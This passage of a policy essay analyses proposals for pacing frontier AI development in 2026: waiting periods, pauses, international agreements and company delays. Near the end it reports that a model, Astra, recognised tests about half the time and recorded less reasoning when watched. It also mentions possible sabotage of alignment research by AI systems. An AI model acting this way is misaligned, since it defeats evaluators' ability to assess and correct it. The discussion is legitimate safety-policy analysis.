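Amodei's second essay also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the authorities to be able to stop the training or the internal use. Rules that apply only when a product is released would come too late, since a company can use a model to speed up its research months before any customer sees it.

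The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. METR's 11-week assessment would fit into 90 days but not into 60. The wait would also slow the acceleration. In Li and colleagues' model of an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress eventually doubles about once every two delays, so it would double every four months with a 60-day delay and every six months with a 90-day delay. If *m* started at 2 and grew at those rates, a window two baseline years wide would last 28 weeks with the 60-day delay and 33 weeks with the 90-day delay, compared with about 13 weeks with a 14-day delay.

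Lifland reports a more detailed forecast from his group's model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and of an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, the forecasters assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps that are not significant individually.

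The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Ball notes that research on alignment or on how models work internally can also improve capabilities. A company that decides for itself which projects count as safety work could continue some of its capability research during the wait.

Chan and colleagues list further ways to keep people involved in the step from one model to the next. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given time, or work with data centres to prepare to pause particular research workloads. A limit on capability growth would directly limit *m*. If developers could make only one baseline year of progress every six months, a window two baseline years wide would last a year. But regulators would have to measure progress well enough to enforce the limit, and a company could try to score badly on the tests.

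Anyone who can block a training run can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except a favoured one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expected the large companies, with their many lawyers, to write the rules in their own favour.

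Amodei's answer is a well-defined administrative process that leaves little room for secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

### Spending a lead on a pause

A developer with a lead over its rivals can pause without anyone's agreement. In Finnveden's version, a cautious group keeps up with its competitors until further progress would bring a significant risk of an AI takeover. It then stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment until the others catch up. With a six-month lead, and at his figure of 15 times human serial speed, each AI researcher could do seven and a half years of work during the pause.

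A lead shrinks in calendar time as research accelerates. If a rival is two months behind when *m* is 2, it has four baseline months of research to make up. If its AI researchers later raise its *m* to 10, it can do that research in 12 days. Finnveden accounts for this by measuring the lead using the speed competitors will have once they reach the leader's level, rather than their current speed.

Leads were short in 2026 even without this effect. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company paused, another would therefore usually have a similar model within a few months, whatever China did.

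In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can secure their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. American companies would suddenly lose their lead and be unable to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Mowshowitz says Christiano wants the pause to last until both alignment and security are in a much better state.

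Christiano had already said in September, on joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). His argument about theft implies that security has to come before a pause, because a company that pauses with poor security gives thieves more time to take its most advanced model. If they succeed, the company has used up its lead and someone less cautious may carry on from the same point.

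Finnveden adds that training is expensive, so a leader may have to sell access to its models to pay for the next one, and selling access is likely to reveal something about how it built them. The leader would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, when it would have the most to lose by stopping. He thinks well-intentioned people could easily get this wrong.

### Agreements between companies and countries

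In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They explained that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this one of the letter's strengths, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said that people must build the tools before they need them. Shengjia Zhao, another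 signatory, warned that a slowdown works only if it is international and that a bad one could make things worse.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
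2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He did not propose to halt training or technical progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). These measures could lengthen the American lead, but they may make China less willing to agree to the third step.

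The first responses from governments were discouraging. In July, Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that the US president was considering further controls on AI development. But in September he rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The Indian Express lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the opponents, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the proposal.

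Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, their fallback, which they call Plan B, is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down too. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

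A pause before the negotiations uses up part of the American lead without any promise in return. Lifland accepts this because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the lead. If he is right, the United States needs an agreement with China however carefully it uses its lead. If alignment needs only a few extra months, the lead might be enough.

*AI 2040: Plan A* sets out the AI Futures Project's preferred agreement. Its central claim, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), is that avoiding an AI catastrophe requires an agreement between the United States and China. In an 80,000 Hours summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries would pause in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI, and that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment was still unsolved. Countries would also limit growth to one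 doubling a year by giving out tradable allowances for computing power.

Plan A therefore stops progress at a level where AI systems could do expert alignment research, so *a* stays high while *m* falls towards zero. This would give people all the calendar time they needed if the window were still open at that level. But fast AI systems that match top experts at almost everything might already be able to overpower society, especially in large numbers. Life would also still change quickly during the pause, since in the scenario the economy grows by about 85% in a year and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

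Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, would stop earlier. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would then use it to halt frontier AI development worldwide until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophe. MIRI's researchers say this could take decades. A halt soon after 2025 would come before AI systems could do whole alignment projects, so people would do most of the alignment work.

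They compare the halt with three other courses. The first is a US government project to build advanced AI before anyone else, and the second is to leave development to companies under light regulation. They judge that both carry a high risk of losing control of AI. The third is a standoff in which countries keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate its risk of lost control as medium and its risk of war as high, and they doubt its stability because it works only while countries can see and reach each other's projects. They rate the halt's risks of lost control, misuse and war as low, but concede that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

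An agreement is probably easier to verify while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. If AI researchers find ways to train dangerous models with far fewer, inspectors will have much more to look for. This is a reason to prepare verification tools early and to limit research on algorithms as well as the number of chips.

### Delayed benefits and untrustworthy AI labour

If AI could cure diseases, delaying it would harm people who need those cures. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for moving fast towards superintelligence and then pausing only briefly. A late pause lets researchers study the system they are worried about. But if the argument about the window is right, a late pause is also the hardest to time, because capabilities are advancing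 fastest by then.

How much people lose from a slowdown depends mainly on how long it lasts. In the example at the start of this section, lowering *m* from 10 to 5 delays the end of the window by about ten weeks. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writes that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown and are still far from using them fully. But if a halt lasted several decades, many people who might have benefited from further progress would die before it ended.

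Some people also fear that a halt would never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. She also argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop too much. Her reply is convincing if the danger is anywhere near as great as she believes, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely would give more weight to the lost benefits.

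Slowing down may also be pointless if people can't trust the AI systems that do the alignment research. Doubling the time would then double the amount of research with errors, or even sabotage, that nobody can find. But people could use some of the extra time to check the research or do more of it themselves. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI surpasses human level. A slowdown would give researchers time to look for that evidence.

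How long a slowdown has to last depends heavily on how much one trusts AI labour. In one forum discussion, a participant who assumed the automated researchers would be aligned well enough thought a couple of months could be enough. Another was somewhat optimistic if there were a delay of one to three years at the critical point. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants many years and does not expect the companies' "nebulous plans" for automated safety research to shorten this to one or two. MIRI's researchers think a slowdown would have to last decades.

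The participant who wanted one to three years also estimated that avoiding a catastrophe might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years, which is 150,000 researcher-years. In Greenblatt's faster scenario, this would take about three years with 5% of the AI labour assigned to alignment, or about eight weeks with all of it. But if the 500 years of work had to happen in sequence, researchers working 50 times as fast as people would need ten years.

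Amodei's objection to stopping early is also relevant to MIRI's plan. He thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act independently to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He considers the models of 2026 an almost endless source of insight. That makes a slowdown more useful now than in 2023, but it doesn't show that researchers need still more capable models before they stop.

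### What the companies did in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The newsletter Transformer reported, under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

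Both policies make a company's caution depend on what its competitors do, so they are weakest in a close race. Rodriguez explains that companies want such clauses because when one holds back for a week, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Each company may want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first.

Even so, both companies held back several times that year:

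| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | About two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it had better safeguards |
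| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Some of these steps did not slow capability research. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, but this did not necessarily lower *m*, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. The first OpenAI pause did interrupt training, for a little more than two weeks according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. At an *m* of 2, stopping all progress for two weeks would have prevented four weeks of progress at the baseline rate, but OpenAI stopped only part of its training.

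The pause also ended before evaluators knew whether Astra was safe. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't reach a conclusion, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The Associated Press reported that in late September, after a further incident, OpenAI made its resumption depend on safeguards instead of a date. This is a better rule if the company applies it strictly.

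Anthropic's autumn delay is the clearest case of a company slowing a frontier model before anything had gone wrong. Amodei said no security incident had caused it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would delay training further if it was not satisfied in January. Anthropic also began a trial of the 14-day waiting period.

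Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's group calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued small-scale research during the delay, so it could put more improvements into the model when training began. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is more important for slowing capabilities, provided Anthropic keeps to it throughout the takeoff.

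Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and that two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

METR examined Anthropic during the same months and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic had not slowed down. The finding does show that the company was accelerating while its chief executive called for a slowdown, and one of its unreleased models finished training in September or October. But METR's estimate covers the whole period since October 2025, and the delay to pretraining began only in November, so the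 estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that only Anthropic will decide when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it postponed the training by more than a month to protect the weights. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so this is some evidence that the postponement was real, but it doesn't show how much capability research continued.

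Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators could check how a company used its models and chips during a delay. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying METR's assessment was separate from this arrangement. An evaluator inside only one company could confirm that the company had slowed down, but the company would still not know whether its rivals had.
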